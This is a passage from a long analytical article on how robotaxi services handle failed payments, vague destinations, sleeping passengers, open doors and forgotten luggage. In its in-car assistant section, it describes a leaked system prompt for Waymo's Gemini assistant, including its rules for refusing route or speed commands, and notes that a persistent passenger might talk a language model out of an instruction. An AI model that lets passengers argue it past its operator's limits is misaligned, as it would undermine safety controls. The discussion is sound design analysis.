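The assumption about staff time is reasonable. When a Tesla passenger asks to pull over, the car stops at the nearest safe location and a representative contacts the passenger through the screen. A passenger forced to leave the car would probably need a longer conversation. Smith also found that a Waymo could take several minutes and several city blocks to stop after he asked it to end a ride, so the car would cover some of the unpaid distance before stopping.

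The $15 also overstates the loss because it is the price charged to the customer. Unless another customer needed the car, driving a few extra miles costs the company less than it charges for them.

Refusing the extension is the cheapest option, but it works only while the car can still reach the original address for the original price. The software should therefore check the new fare with the bank before it accepts the new destination. If the check fails, the app can let the passenger try another card, and otherwise the car should keep to the original address. If the decline arrives late, perhaps because of a poor connection, and the car is already well past that address, the company should finish the ride and bill the passenger.

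Even a timely refusal can be unsafe. A passenger may have changed the destination because someone followed them from the bar, or because nobody was at home to let them in. The company cannot learn the reason from a card number, so a passenger who objects to the refusal should be able to reach a person with the authority to approve $15.

Uber's practice of splitting the bill is closest to finishing the trip and charging later. Waymo does not explain what happens if the bank declines an updated price. Cruise's policy also did not cover what happened after a failed authorisation.

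### Keeping payment apart from driving

By the same reasoning, a payment failure may affect future service but should never affect driving safety or the passenger's ability to get out. The simplest way to apply this rule is to keep the trip state separate from the payment record, which shows whether the fare is held, short, paid or owed. The trip state may affect payment, as in DiDi's interface, where payment becomes possible when the trip ends. But a failed payment should not change the trip state once the car is moving, and it should never be an input to the automated driving system.

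The company still has plenty of control. Before departure, it can refuse to start the ride, because the passenger is still at the pickup point and can get out. During the ride, it can refuse an extension, because the passenger has no agreement for the extra distance and will still reach the originally agreed destination. After the ride, it can block the passenger's account.

Suspending an account as soon as a payment fails could leave a passenger in a moving car unable to request a stop or contact support through the app. The suspension should therefore begin after everyone has got out, and the buttons in the car should work whoever is paying. Waymo's terms, however, allow it to suspend a passenger's right to use the service at any time without notice, and WeRide may interrupt service at any time over unpaid fees. Neither clause makes an exception for a ride in progress, though the companies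 may well wait until the ride ends in practice.

A useful comparison is Zevo, a company that rents cars to people who drive them. If a customer's debt is large enough, Zevo gives them a 24-hour grace period and then prevents them from driving the car. They can still get into it to retrieve their belongings, according to Zevo's *Payment Deadlines*.

A passenger could try to exploit the principle by extending a ride again and again, but the principle doesn't oblige the company to accept. The car can complete the last trip the company agreed to and decline any more.

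### Unpaid fares and locked doors in law

Failing to pay a fare is not automatically a crime. New York's theft of services law explicitly covers taxis, but it applies to people who intend to avoid the lawful charge. A passenger whose bank declines their card may not have that intent.

In English law, whether a passenger who leaves without paying commits an offence can depend on when payment is due. Under the Theft Act 1978, people commit an offence if they dishonestly make off without paying when they know that payment on the spot is expected. In *R v Allen* (1985), the House of Lords decided that they must intend never to pay. In *R v Vincent* (2001), the Court of Appeal decided that an agreement to pay later removes the expectation of payment on the spot. This offence would be hard to apply to a passenger who leaves a robotaxi that bills afterwards, because the service expects passengers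 to leave before they pay. Using a stolen card, however, could be fraud.

A company is in a much weaker legal position if it locks the passenger in. False imprisonment means confining someone without lawful authority, and it can be both a crime and grounds for a lawsuit. In *Sunbolf v Alford* (1838), an English court held that an innkeeper could not detain a guest over an unpaid bill. A court in Maine held a yacht owner liable in *Whittaker v Sandford* (1912) for refusing a woman a boat to shore. Using software to keep a taxi's doors locked would similarly deny the passenger a way out.

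A robotaxi company might cite *Robinson v Balmain New Ferry Company* (1910) in its defence. A man had paid to enter a wharf in Sydney, changed his mind about taking the ferry, and refused to pay a penny to leave through the turnstile. The Privy Council found that the ferry company had not falsely imprisoned him, because he had agreed to leave by boat and the penny was a reasonable condition for leaving the way he came. A robotaxi company could argue that its passengers also accepted conditions, but the man could still have taken the ferry, while a passenger in a locked car has no other exit.

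Many American states let shopkeepers briefly hold people they reasonably suspect of stealing goods. Relying on that rule to hold a taxi passenger over an unpaid fare would be risky, especially with nobody in the car to notice if the passenger panicked or fell ill. The company could more safely send a bill, suspend the account or, if it has evidence of fraud, give the police the account details.

### Would lenient rules invite abuse?

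A dishonest passenger who knew these rules could book a short ride, extend it across the city on a nearly empty prepaid card, and open a new account the next day. A human taxi driver could argue with the passenger. Friends might copy the trick, and honest passengers would eventually pay higher fares as a result.

Checking the new fare before accepting the extension defeats most of the scheme. Late declines, stolen cards and billing after the ride still put the whole fare at risk. Suspension deters repeat offenders only if they cannot easily return. Waymo normally allows one account per person and ties it to a Google account, which is fairly easy to replace. An identity card like the one Apollo Go required is much harder to replace, but requiring one would shut out some honest customers.

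Larger holds would also reduce the losses. If a company held $35 for every $20 ride, the hold would already cover the extension in the example. But larger holds would mostly hurt honest passengers with little money. Someone with $25 in the bank could no longer take the $20 ride, and Cruise warned that a hold could reduce a customer's available credit for up to seven business days after the company released it.

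A company can afford to be more lenient if fewer passengers fail to pay. Waymo, Tesla, Uber and WeRide do not give a rate of non-payment in their payment pages and terms, so the rates here are invented. Suppose the average fare is $20 and each failure to pay costs the company $15. Waymo provided about 51,000 rides a day in California in September. At that volume, one failure in 1,000 rides would cost $765 a day, or 0.075% of fares, and one in 20 would cost $38,250 a day, or 3.75%.

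A company could probably ignore the first figure but not the second. If losses approached that level, it could require full payment in advance from new accounts, or from customers with unpaid bills, without changing how it treats anyone already in a car.

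## A passenger who gives no destination, or an unclear or changing one

A service can't quote a fare or place a hold until it knows where the passenger is going, so Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all ask for a destination at booking. Waymo also needs the destination to plan the route before the trip starts, and its app draws one line from the car to the passenger and another from the passenger to the destination. The software can also use the destination to check that the trip stays inside the service area, estimate when the car will be free, and detect when the car has reached it.

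A car that accepted a passenger with no destination would have no route and no way to tell when the ride should end. It would have to wait at the kerb, perhaps blocking traffic, or drive around until the passenger decided. When the app requires an address first, the passenger can take as long as they like to choose without holding up a car.

Zoox was stricter when it opened to the public in Las Vegas, where passengers could travel only between a few pre-approved places on the Strip, according to Fortune (2025). This prevented vague addresses but excluded most of the city. In San Francisco, Zoox passengers can pick a suggested place, type an address or drop a pin on a map, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s Zoox Robotaxis Hit San Francisco Streets*.

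The requirement ensures only that somebody chose a destination at booking. The passenger may have chosen the wrong one, may no longer want to go there, or may be sharing the car with someone who didn't choose it.

### Six cases and their defaults

Some passengers just want to drive around. Waymo's closest option is a trip with up to four stops, which can finish where it began. Passengers can stay in the car for about five minutes at a stop. If they get out, the car leaves. Waymo saves the itinerary for up to 30 minutes and sends a car when they ask to continue. This works for a scenic loop, but the passenger has to plan it.

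A passenger may need to leave at once and choose an address later, like the hero of *Total Recall*. One proposal is to offer that passenger a provisional destination, such as a busy, well-lit public place a few minutes away. The car would then have a route, a price and an end to the trip, and the passenger could change the address on the way. Otherwise, the car should stay parked while rider support calls in to ask what is wrong, as Waymo's staff already do when passengers don't start the ride.

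A vague place name is easier to deal with because the app can show choices, but passengers need to be able to tell them apart. A blind reviewer on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, searched Zoox's app for "BART", the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, and got a list of entries called "BART" at seemingly random distances, with no station names. Waymo lets passengers compare nearby drop-off spots, move the point on a map or satellite image, and see how long they would have to walk. According to Asianet Newsable, an early update to Tesla's app warned passengers if their destination was about to close.

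Waymo and Tesla passengers can change their destination in the app during a ride, and Tesla passengers can also do so before the car reaches the pickup, according to Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi*. Waymo shows the new price whenever a passenger changes the destination or adds a stop, according to its *Announcements*. Passengers who dislike the drop-off spot can tap "Pull ahead", and the car looks for another one nearby. This would have helped the rider in Deng and He's study who had to get out beside a long guardrail.

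Zoox's manual describes how to end a ride early but not how to redirect it. After a request to pull over, support staff speak to the passengers to confirm it before the car stops. Baidu does not appear to have published comparable instructions for Apollo Go.

Human drivers can refuse a change of destination. The ride-hailing company Ryde gives its drivers about 60 seconds to accept or decline one, according to its *How to accept destination change requests*. A driverless car has no driver to decide, so the software should keep the last confirmed destination until it has checked that the car can reach the new one and that the payment will cover the trip.

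Two passengers who disagree do not have equal control. At Waymo and Tesla, destination changes go through the app, which favours the person who booked. Pull-over buttons are also on the car's screen, so a companion may be able to stop a ride but not redirect it. This division seems sensible, although neither company presents it as a rule for settling arguments. But Waymo lets passengers cancel a request to pull over, so one person could cancel a stop the other had requested. Rider support should speak to both passengers after conflicting requests.

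Tesla asks passengers for a destination inside its service area when they book, but they may want to go outside it during the ride. The car should then keep its current destination. The app should explain why and could also suggest a station the car can reach. Waymo already encourages passengers to combine its rides with public transport by giving some in the Bay Area a $2.85 credit.

A destination can also become unreachable after the ride starts. Waymo's cars may take another route if they miss a turn or need to avoid a busy junction, and they may stop a short walk away if a closure or parked cars block the exact spot.

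Waymo ended Sam Schwartz's ride early in San Francisco, and its support staff told him to find another one, probably with Uber or Lyft. He had to walk back to his hotel with his wife, who has difficulty walking long distances. A Waymo spokesperson said the operations team had learned of a planned protest, and the company refunded the fare. Benzinga took this account from a Business Insider interview. It is unclear whether the protest blocked the destination or only the roads leading to it.

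After a flat tyre, a mechanical problem or a collision, Waymo contacts the passengers immediately and sends someone to help. It does less for passengers whose destination is unreachable, though they may need help just as much. Before ending such a ride, support staff could ask how far everyone can walk, offer to return them to the pickup point, or book another car. Returning is often practical because the car has just come from there.

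The service should also limit how often it moves the drop-off. In InsideEVs' *‘Completely Drove Straight Past Us’*, a man leaving a concert complained that Waymo had repeatedly moved his pickup point, eventually to another block. Repeated changes to the drop-off would be even more annoying for someone with heavy luggage. After two changes, say, the software could stop looking for a better spot and ask the passenger to choose.

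| Situation | Safe default | What companies document | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No destination | Stay parked and ask | A destination is required at booking; Waymo calls passengers who board but do not start | A nearby public place as a provisional destination |
| Vague place name | Offer nearby choices | Waymo shows alternative spots; Zoox accepts an address, a suggestion or a pin | Always naming the station, branch or entrance |
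| Change of mind | Keep the last confirmed destination until a new one is accepted | Waymo and Tesla take changes in the app; Zoox can end the ride | Support staff help anyone who cannot use the app |
| Passengers disagree | Keep the last confirmed destination | Waymo and Tesla take changes through the app | Support staff speak to both passengers |
| Outside the service area | Refuse the address and keep the current destination | Tesla asks for a destination inside the area shown | A reachable stop with onward transport |
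| Unreachable during the ride | Reroute, then offer a nearby stop | Waymo reroutes or adds a short walk | After a time limit, stop somewhere suitable and arrange another ride |

### How much a passenger may direct the car

In 2017, before most people could ride in a driverless taxi, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* that passengers change their minds and sometimes insist on a particular route, as he often did with inexperienced drivers. He doubted that people would want to do this through an app and guessed that they would expect to talk to the car. To simplify the problem, he considered one sensible adult rather than a carload of teenagers shouting instructions.

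Brooks thought the car might need that adult's advice. Roadworks once closed the only legal way out of his street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. He would have expected a driverless car to do the same if he told it to, but he added that perhaps it shouldn't obey if it knew the passenger had dementia. He also asked whether passengers without a driving licence would be driving illegally if they gave detailed instructions, and whether the car would need to know they had none.

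Waymo and Tesla have largely avoided the licence question by letting passengers control the trip but not the driving. Passengers can choose a destination and ask the car to stop, but the companies' instructions give no way to order a turn or a higher speed. Remote staff now give the advice that Brooks expected from passengers. A passenger doesn't need a licence, since Waymo accepts unaccompanied 13-year-olds in Nashville with a parent's permission.

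This also answers Brooks's dementia example in its original form, because the car should ignore an order to go the wrong way whoever gives it. A harder case is a passenger with dementia who enters the address of a house they sold 20 years ago. The address is valid, the payment works and the car can drive there. If the app asks for confirmation, the passenger may confidently say yes.

Waymo offers some protection by letting passengers share their trip's progress with relatives. But its rules don't let a relative book a car for someone else and stay at home. A service could let a passenger and a carer agree on a list of destinations in advance, and call the carer before a trip anywhere else. That would also let a controlling relative restrict an adult who is capable of choosing where to go, so the passenger should have to consent and be able to withdraw that consent. The rider instructions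 from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox describe no such arrangement.

### What happens when passengers talk to the car

Brooks was partly right about voice. In July 2026 Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) announced an assistant for the Ojai, the company's newest vehicle. The assistant uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, and Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) confirmed in August that it was in the cars. After pressing an icon, a passenger can ask for cooler air or the history of a monument. The assistant, which is still a test version, can pass on a request to pull over but has no other control over the car's movement or route.

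The best evidence on how the assistant handles unclear requests predates its release. In December 2025 the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found its system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give a language model, in the code of Waymo's app (Gülen, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant*). She described the prompt, which is more than 1,200 lines long, in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*. The released assistant may differ considerably, and it can request a stop, which the earlier prompt did not allow.

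The prompt recommends a method called "Guess and Confirm" for mumbled speech. If the assistant catches only the word "music", it asks whether the passenger meant music. If the words are clear but could mean several things, it offers the likely options. For example, a passenger who says the car is stuffy has to choose between changing the temperature and changing the fan speed.

The assistant answers requests about the trip more firmly. If a passenger wants to get out on the other side of the street, it directs them to the app. If they tell it to go faster, turn or drive more aggressively, it says that it cannot control the car. If they make the same unsupported request three times, it changes the subject or suggests the support button.

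The assistant also has no function for changing the route. It can adjust the air and lights, skip a song, look up the car's location and call rider support. Leaving out the route function is a stronger safeguard than instructing the assistant to refuse, because a persistent passenger might persuade a language model to ignore an instruction.

One rule in the prompt looks mistaken. If a passenger in a moving car asks to be let out, the assistant mentions the pull-over button. But if they ask whether they can get out "now" as the car approaches its destination, it tells them only that they can leave when the car stops there. The rule seems to be meant for impatient passengers, but someone who feels threatened by a companion might use the same words. The prompt's separate rule for emergencies would help only if the assistant recognised the danger.

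The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook* notes that the prompt follows a pattern of triggers, instructions and responses. Like anyone listing passenger surprises, Waymo's developers therefore could not foresee every case, but a language model can still respond to a request that matches none of the triggers.

Voice control would still help passengers who cannot easily use a screen. The AppleVis reviewer wanted to tell a Zoox car to close its doors and start the ride. Letting passengers say their destination would help too, provided the car read the full address back.

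### Guessing what a passenger wants

Some researchers want cars to respond to needs that passengers haven't put into words. In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) say that earlier systems mostly turn commands such as "slow down" or "turn left" directly into driving actions. Their system, Intent2Drive, also takes into account the passenger's mood, health, behaviour and circumstances.

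To train it, the researchers collected questionnaires and interviews from 226 adults between April and June 2026. Participants described what they might need and say in situations such as commuting, travel sickness or a rush to hospital, which produced 1,120 usable examples. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, copy each example and change up to three details so that a different driving style would suit the passenger. The Holistic Passenger Intent Dataset (HPID) contains both the originals and the copies, 2,240 examples in all. The researchers kept 240 of the originals for testing.

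Intent2Drive uses Qwen3-4B, a small language model trained further on HPID. The model first lists the passenger's purpose, destination, urgency, condition, travel preference and tolerance of risk. From these it produces a trip objective, such as a hospital, and an aggressive, standard or conservative driving style. In one example, a nauseous passenger says she wishes the car would slow down or stop. The correct output is a safe place at the roadside and conservative driving.

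The trained model got the trip objective right in 81.25% of the test examples and the driving style in 85.42%, up from 37.50% and 60.83% before the extra training. Writing down the passenger's state first helped only a little. A version that skipped this step scored 79.17% on the trip objective, or about five fewer correct examples out of 240.

These scores probably overstate what a car could do. With only the passenger's words, average accuracy across the two outputs was 51.25%. Adding information about the passenger's background, feelings and behaviour, and about any emergency, raised it to 58.96%. Adding a written description of the scenario raised it further to 83.34%, but that description can contain the answer. In one example, a mother holding a baby asks for a smooth ride without mentioning where she is going, while the description states that she urgently needs to reach a hospital.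 A real taxi would have no such description, although it would have a booked destination.

Luo and colleagues also connected the system to a route planner in nuPlan, a driving simulator. In one set of tests, where other traffic replayed recorded movements, the combined system scored 93.02, close to the recorded human driving's 93.53. It scored 84.05 when other vehicles could react. The simulator contains no passengers, so the researchers matched traffic scenes with examples from HPID by hand. They have not tested the system with people in real cars.

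The Intent2Drive paper warns that misreading a passenger's intention could lead to inappropriate driving, with potentially serious consequences in an emergency. It describes the system as a research prototype and opposes deployment without extensive real-world testing, estimates of uncertainty, fail-safe limits and human oversight. It also found that people who prefer "aggressive" driving may disagree about what that means, including how closely to follow another car.

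That last point makes Waymo's restriction look sensible. In another HPID example, a mother is late to collect a child from school, and the correct driving style is "aggressive". The planner keeps its safety limits, but a worried parent may want the shortest route without wanting the car to overtake sooner. The car could ask whether she wants the fastest route.

### When to ask and when to act

Asking takes time too, and a car that questioned every request would be tiresome. Suppose a wrong trip costs a passenger 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, and a question costs 10 seconds. If p is the probability that the software has understood the destination correctly, the average cost of acting without asking is 900(1 − p) seconds. Asking is better when:

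900(1 − p) > 10, so p < 1 − 10/900, or about 98.9%

The software should therefore ask unless its confidence exceeds about 98.9%. The threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, as these invented examples show.

| Request | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask unless confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Change the air conditioning | 15 seconds | 33% |
| Go to a destination that the car reads aloud, with time to correct it | 1 minute | 83% |
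| Go to a destination with no chance to correct it | 15 minutes | 98.9% |
| Go to an airport terminal, with a flight at stake | 3 hours | 99.9% |

This is a good reason for an assistant to guess what temperature the passenger wants but ask about the address. The second row is also useful, because a car that reads the destination aloud as it sets off makes a mistake much less serious without requiring an answer.

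The calculation assumes that passengers catch every mistake when asked. Passengers who hear the same question on every ride may start saying yes without listening. If they miss half the mistakes, asking saves only half as much, and the threshold falls to about 97.8%. Naming the place and the street in the question is more likely to get their attention than asking whether the destination is correct.

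The software's confidence also has to match its accuracy, so about 99 in 100 of the requests it rates at 99% should be right. Intent2Drive got 18.75% of trip objectives wrong, well above the 1.1% threshold. If all of those errors led to wrong trips, acting without asking would lose an average of 169 seconds per request, compared with 10 seconds for a question. Even a perfect score on the 240 test examples would not have justified skipping the question, because the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2% after 240 independent trials with no mistakes.

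Sometimes the passenger doesn't answer at all. If the car already has a confirmed destination, it should keep going there, because the passenger chose it and rider support can call before the car arrives. If there is no confirmed destination, the car should stay where it is until someone has spoken to the passenger, because it has no good basis for guessing where to go.

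## A passenger who does not get out, or leaves the door open

The trip may not be over when the car brings a silent passenger to a confirmed destination. The service software should end the trip only when the cabin is empty, the doors are shut and the luggage is out, all of which depend on the passenger.

The doors are the easiest to check, because a switch in each latch can show whether the door is closed. A Waymo will not move if a door is even slightly ajar (Dnistran, 2025, *Waymo Ditched Drivers, But It’s Paying People To Close Robotaxi Doors*).

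Confirming that the cabin is empty is harder. If a seat belt is released and a door opens and shuts, somebody has probably left, but another passenger may still be inside. A seat weight sensor can register a heavy bag as a child. Camera images resolve many of these cases, and Waymo's remote agents can look at the doubtful ones.

Forgotten luggage is the hardest to detect, because a cabin camera can show a bag on the seat but not a suitcase in a closed trunk. The car may register that the trunk has opened, but that doesn't prove that anyone took the suitcase out.

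As a backup to the sensors, the software can alert rider support if nobody has got out after a set time. Waymo publishes how long its cars wait at pickups and at stops along the way, but neither Waymo nor Tesla appears to publish a time limit for a passenger who stays in the car at the end of the trip.

| Condition | Main evidence | An error that holds the car | An error that lets it go too soon |
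|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin empty | Cameras, seat belts, seat sensors | A coat on the seat looks like a person | A passenger lying on the floor is out of view |
| Doors shut | Latch switches | A seat belt stops the door from closing | A passenger shuts the door and walks round to the trunk |
| Luggage out | Cabin cameras, trunk lid | Rubbish looks like a forgotten bag | A suitcase is still in the closed trunk |

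### Asleep on arrival

In 2025, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo during a six-minute trip home in Los Angeles. A support agent repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended and asked if he was OK. *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, a report by Bloomberg journalists published in the Los Angeles Times, describes the incident and is the main public source on sleeping passengers.

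Support staff usually start by speaking to the passenger through the speakers and looking at them through the cabin cameras. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require staff to call 911. The dispatcher then decides how urgent the call is. In Austin, dispatchers treat it as a possible heart attack if staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. An emergency crew then does a welfare check, which means going to see whether the passenger is well.

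The hour in Kasendar's case is hard to interpret because the report does not give the time of the 911 call. The agent may have seen him breathing and reasonably kept trying to wake him. If nobody could see whether he was breathing, an hour was far too long, because a person whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes.

In 2023, three San Francisco agencies complained to a California regulator about 911 responses to Cruise cars. Three times since December 2022, emergency crews had gone to help passengers who did not answer the car's voice link and found them asleep, according to Popular Science's *San Francisco is pushing back against the rise of robotaxis*.

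Austin has since recorded far more of these passengers, whom its police and firefighters call "sleepers". Roger Patterson, a commander with Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services, said the city received 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. He said crews took the passenger to hospital in only about 3% of cases.

Austin officials also said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. San Francisco officials did not give Bloomberg a number despite repeated requests, so the figure is second-hand. It may cover medical emergencies as well as sleeping passengers, because the Bloomberg report discusses both just before giving the figure.

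Calculating a rate from these counts would require the number of rides Waymo provided in each city over the same months. Austin's 99 calls may reflect a large number of rides rather than a higher share of passengers falling asleep. The counts also exclude passengers who woke up when the agent spoke. Bloomberg found that robotaxi companies do not publish statistics on sleeping passengers, so there are no comparable figures for Zoox, Tesla or Apollo Go.

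Patterson discussed the sleepers at a city council meeting in April 2026, almost certainly the joint committee meeting on the 29th. The City of Austin's agenda, *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026), lists him among four officials due to speak about emergency crews and driverless cars. The council had called the meeting mainly because a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting on 1 March. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to attend, saying it had already had "substantive conversations" with city and state leaders, so nobody from the company was there to answer questions about the 99 calls.

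The changes that followed concern traffic and do not affect how support staff deal with a sleeping passenger. Waymo said it had updated its procedure for keeping cars away from major emergencies to match or exceed the 1,000-foot radius that the city requests, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. The city asked all the companies for the same restriction, details of their disaster planning and regular meetings.

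### Is the emergency call worth making?

About 3% of 99 calls is three people, so Austin sent out 33 crews for each passenger who went to hospital. Let C be the cost of one response, p the share of calls that turn out to be real emergencies and H the harm that a response prevents in a real emergency. Calling is worthwhile when:

p × H > C, so H > C/0.03, or about 33 × C

If each response cost a hypothetical $1,000, calls would be justified when they prevented more than about $33,000 of harm per real case. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more. At $10 million, the calls would pay for themselves if one in 10,000 saved a life. Austin was receiving calls at a rate of 132 a year, so one life saved in about 75 years would be enough.

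The 3% is uncertain because it comes from so few people. If three of 99 passengers went to hospital, the long-run share could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.6%, which would put the threshold between about 12 and 160 times the cost of a response. Even the highest threshold, $160,000, would be far below the value of a life.

However, a trip to hospital does not prove that someone's life was at risk. A crew might take in a very drunk passenger as a precaution who might have recovered safely at home, so three hospital trips could mean three lives saved or none. The 3% can also understate the benefit, because a crew may treat someone in the car who then doesn't need a hospital.

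The calculation also counts a crew's time only as a financial cost. A crew checking a sleeper may be unable to reach somebody else quickly, which was Patterson's main concern. If such delays caused one extra death in every 10,000 calls, they would cancel out the benefit of saving one life in 10,000.

These objections matter less if support staff can wake more passengers before calling. Suppose a louder message or flashing cabin lights had woken half of the 96 passengers who did not go to hospital. Austin would have received 51 calls instead of 99, and three of them, or about 6%, would have led to a hospital trip. The threshold would fall from 33 times the cost of a response to 17 times, without leaving out anyone who needed help.

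Waiting longer also reduces false alarms, but it is dangerous for a passenger whose heart has stopped. The agent should find out as early as possible whether the passenger is breathing, and call emergency services at once if they can't tell. If the passenger is clearly breathing, the agent can spend a few more minutes trying to wake them, though some overdoses, strokes and diabetic emergencies leave a person breathing but unresponsive. A passenger who still doesn't wake needs someone to examine them.

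Better sensors would help with this decision. Some family cars already use radar to detect the breathing of a child left on the back seat. With a similar sensor in a robotaxi, the dispatcher could check whether a passenger who has slumped out of the camera's view is breathing, and would not have to assume a heart attack.

### Who pays for the visit?

The formula adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears or receives them. Kasendar paid his original $8 fare and nothing for the hour he spent asleep at his destination, while the public paid for the firefighters. Waymo lost the use of a car for that hour and probably missed one or two fares, since each car provides about 19 rides a day, based on the company's February figures.

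A company also benefits from a false alarm, because the car can return to service once a crew has woken a healthy passenger and helped them out. A company that considered only its own costs would therefore call for almost anyone who did not answer, while the city would want it to try harder to get a response first. Kasendar's long wait suggests that Waymo's staff do not always call quickly, but it is only one case.

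Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated vehicles, told Bloomberg that companies lose much of their incentive to fix a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it. He said local governments were "massively subsidizing" the development and operation of driverless cars.

San Francisco's emergency services made a similar complaint after a power cut in December 2025 left Waymos stranded across the city. Police officers had to help move cars at at least four intersections, sometimes by driving them, according to Futurism. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and at least one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A fire crew called to a sleeping passenger may also need Waymo to answer quickly.

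Emergency crews sometimes need help getting into a driverless taxi. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, wants every company to use the same procedure for immobilising a car, opening its doors and reaching its remote staff. He told Bloomberg that firefighters with four minutes to reach an emergency cannot look up which company's car they are dealing with.

The companies' replies mostly concern passenger safety. Waymo told Bloomberg that it has robust systems and trained staff to support riders, and it has a specialised US team that works with emergency crews. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, argued that its cars can be safer in a medical emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know what to do. Zoox pointed to its emergency call buttons, which a sleeping passenger cannot press. Bloomberg quotes neither company on who should pay for the visits.

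They could make a stronger case by pointing out that some of these passengers had been drinking and might otherwise have driven home, which could have led to far more expensive emergencies. Taxi drivers also call for help when they cannot wake someone, so driverless cars are not responsible for all 99 calls. In a comment quoted by Futurism, Koopman said that the benefits of robotaxis may outweigh the burdens, but that people have to recognise that the burdens exist. Counting the calls from ordinary taxis would show how large this burden is.

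Many American cities charge for repeated false burglar alarms, and they could treat robotaxi companies the same way. A fee for each false alarm might discourage staff from calling about a seriously ill passenger. A yearly charge based on the number of rides would avoid that problem because no single call would change the bill, but it would also give companies less reason to reduce false alarms. Austin probably could not introduce either scheme on its own because, according to the Austin Chronicle, a 2017 Texas law bars local governments from making their own rules for driverless cars.

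A company could also send its own staff first, such as Waymo's roadside assistance team, when a passenger is breathing normally but will not wake. The team would have to arrive quickly to be useful, and the agent should still call 911 if the passenger's condition is unclear. Sending a gig worker would be cheaper but riskier, because the passenger would be asleep, and perhaps drunk, when a stranger opened the door.

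### Paying someone to shut the door

Gig workers are better suited to shutting the doors of Waymo's older cars, the Jaguar I-Paces. In Los Angeles, Waymo has offered $20 to $24 for the job through Honk, an app that towing companies use. In Atlanta, it has tested the same arrangement with DoorDash, a delivery service. One delivery driver there posted an offer they had received of $11.25 to close a door 0.7 miles away, according to Autoblog's *Waymo’s Robotaxis Can’t Close Their Own Doors*.

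The payments are probably a minor expense. It is not clear how often passengers leave doors open, but if it happened once in 1,000 rides, a car that provides 19 rides a day would need help about seven times a year. At $24 a visit, that would come to about $170.

The delay can matter much more than the payment, depending on where the car has stopped. When San Francisco's power cut knocked out traffic lights, Waymos waited in intersections for remote guidance. Dnistran reports that some passengers gave up and walked away, leaving doors partly closed. Those cars could not have moved even if remote staff had found them a safe way through the intersection.

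Automatic doors remove most of the delay. Zoox's cars and Tesla's Cybercab already have them, as does the Ojai, a minivan that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for Waymo. Waymo and DoorDash said in a joint statement that future Waymo vehicles would close their own doors. But Waymo has also been testing the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which Dnistran says has no automatic doors, so it would have to modify that car or keep paying people to close its doors.

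| | Manual door | Automatic door |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger walks away | The car waits for someone to come | The door closes within seconds |
| Seat belt caught in the door | A helper can free it | The motor may stop, and the car still needs a helper |
| Passenger still getting out | The door stays open | The car must detect the person and keep the door open |
| Passenger fetching a suitcase | An open door keeps the car from leaving | The door may close while the passenger is at the trunk |

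Manual doors have a small advantage, described in the last row of the table. A passenger who leaves the door open while unloading the trunk can be confident that the car will not drive away. In a car with automatic doors, the software has to keep the car from leaving during unloading.

### The car that left with a suitcase

Di Jin, a businessman from the San Francisco Bay Area, took a Waymo to San Jose's airport with a suitcase in the trunk. When he got out and pressed the button to open the trunk, it stayed shut and the car drove away. Waymo's support staff told him the car was already on its way to a depot and could not return. He boarded his flight without clothes or work notes, according to Jacobs in *That time when a Waymo robotaxi drove off with a passenger's luggage*.

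Waymo found the suitcase later that day but at first refused to pay for shipping. It offered Jin two free rides to collect the case himself, which he said would take more than two hours. The company later waived the shipping fee.

Jin's trip seems to have ended too early, unlike that of a sleeping passenger, which stays open too long. Jacobs suggests that the software had already ended the ride when Jin pressed the button, so the car moved on to its next task. That fits Jin's account, but Jacobs cites no confirmation from Waymo, and the button or latch may have failed instead. Waymo pointed out that passengers can also open the trunk from the app or the car's screen, though Jin had little time to try either.

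Making every car wait longer would waste a lot of time, because most passengers have nothing in the trunk. An extra 30 seconds after each of Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California would add up to 425 hours of car time a day, and many of those cars would be waiting at busy kerbs.

A more precise rule would depend on whether the trunk has been opened. If it opened during boarding but has not opened since the car arrived, the car should stay and remind the passenger to check it. If the passenger presses the trunk button and the lid doesn't open, the car should also stay, and rider support should call the passenger. Either rule would probably have saved Jin's suitcase, whether the cause was a faulty latch or a trip that ended too soon. A passenger who put nothing in the trunk could dismiss the reminder with a tap.

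The rule needs a time limit, because a passenger may walk off without answering and leave the car blocking the kerb. The car could then move to a legal parking space nearby while support staff tried to reach the passenger. If the car had already left, staff should be able to turn it round. A car heading to a depot can turn back without keeping another passenger waiting, and Jin was still at the terminal.

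## Forbidden conduct and medical emergencies during the ride

A company has to respond faster when passengers fire something out of the window, grab the steering wheel or go into labour than when they forget a suitcase, which can be dealt with later by phone. The car is moving and has no driver to notice the problem, so the company has to find out some other way and then decide quickly whether the car should stop.

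### How a company finds out

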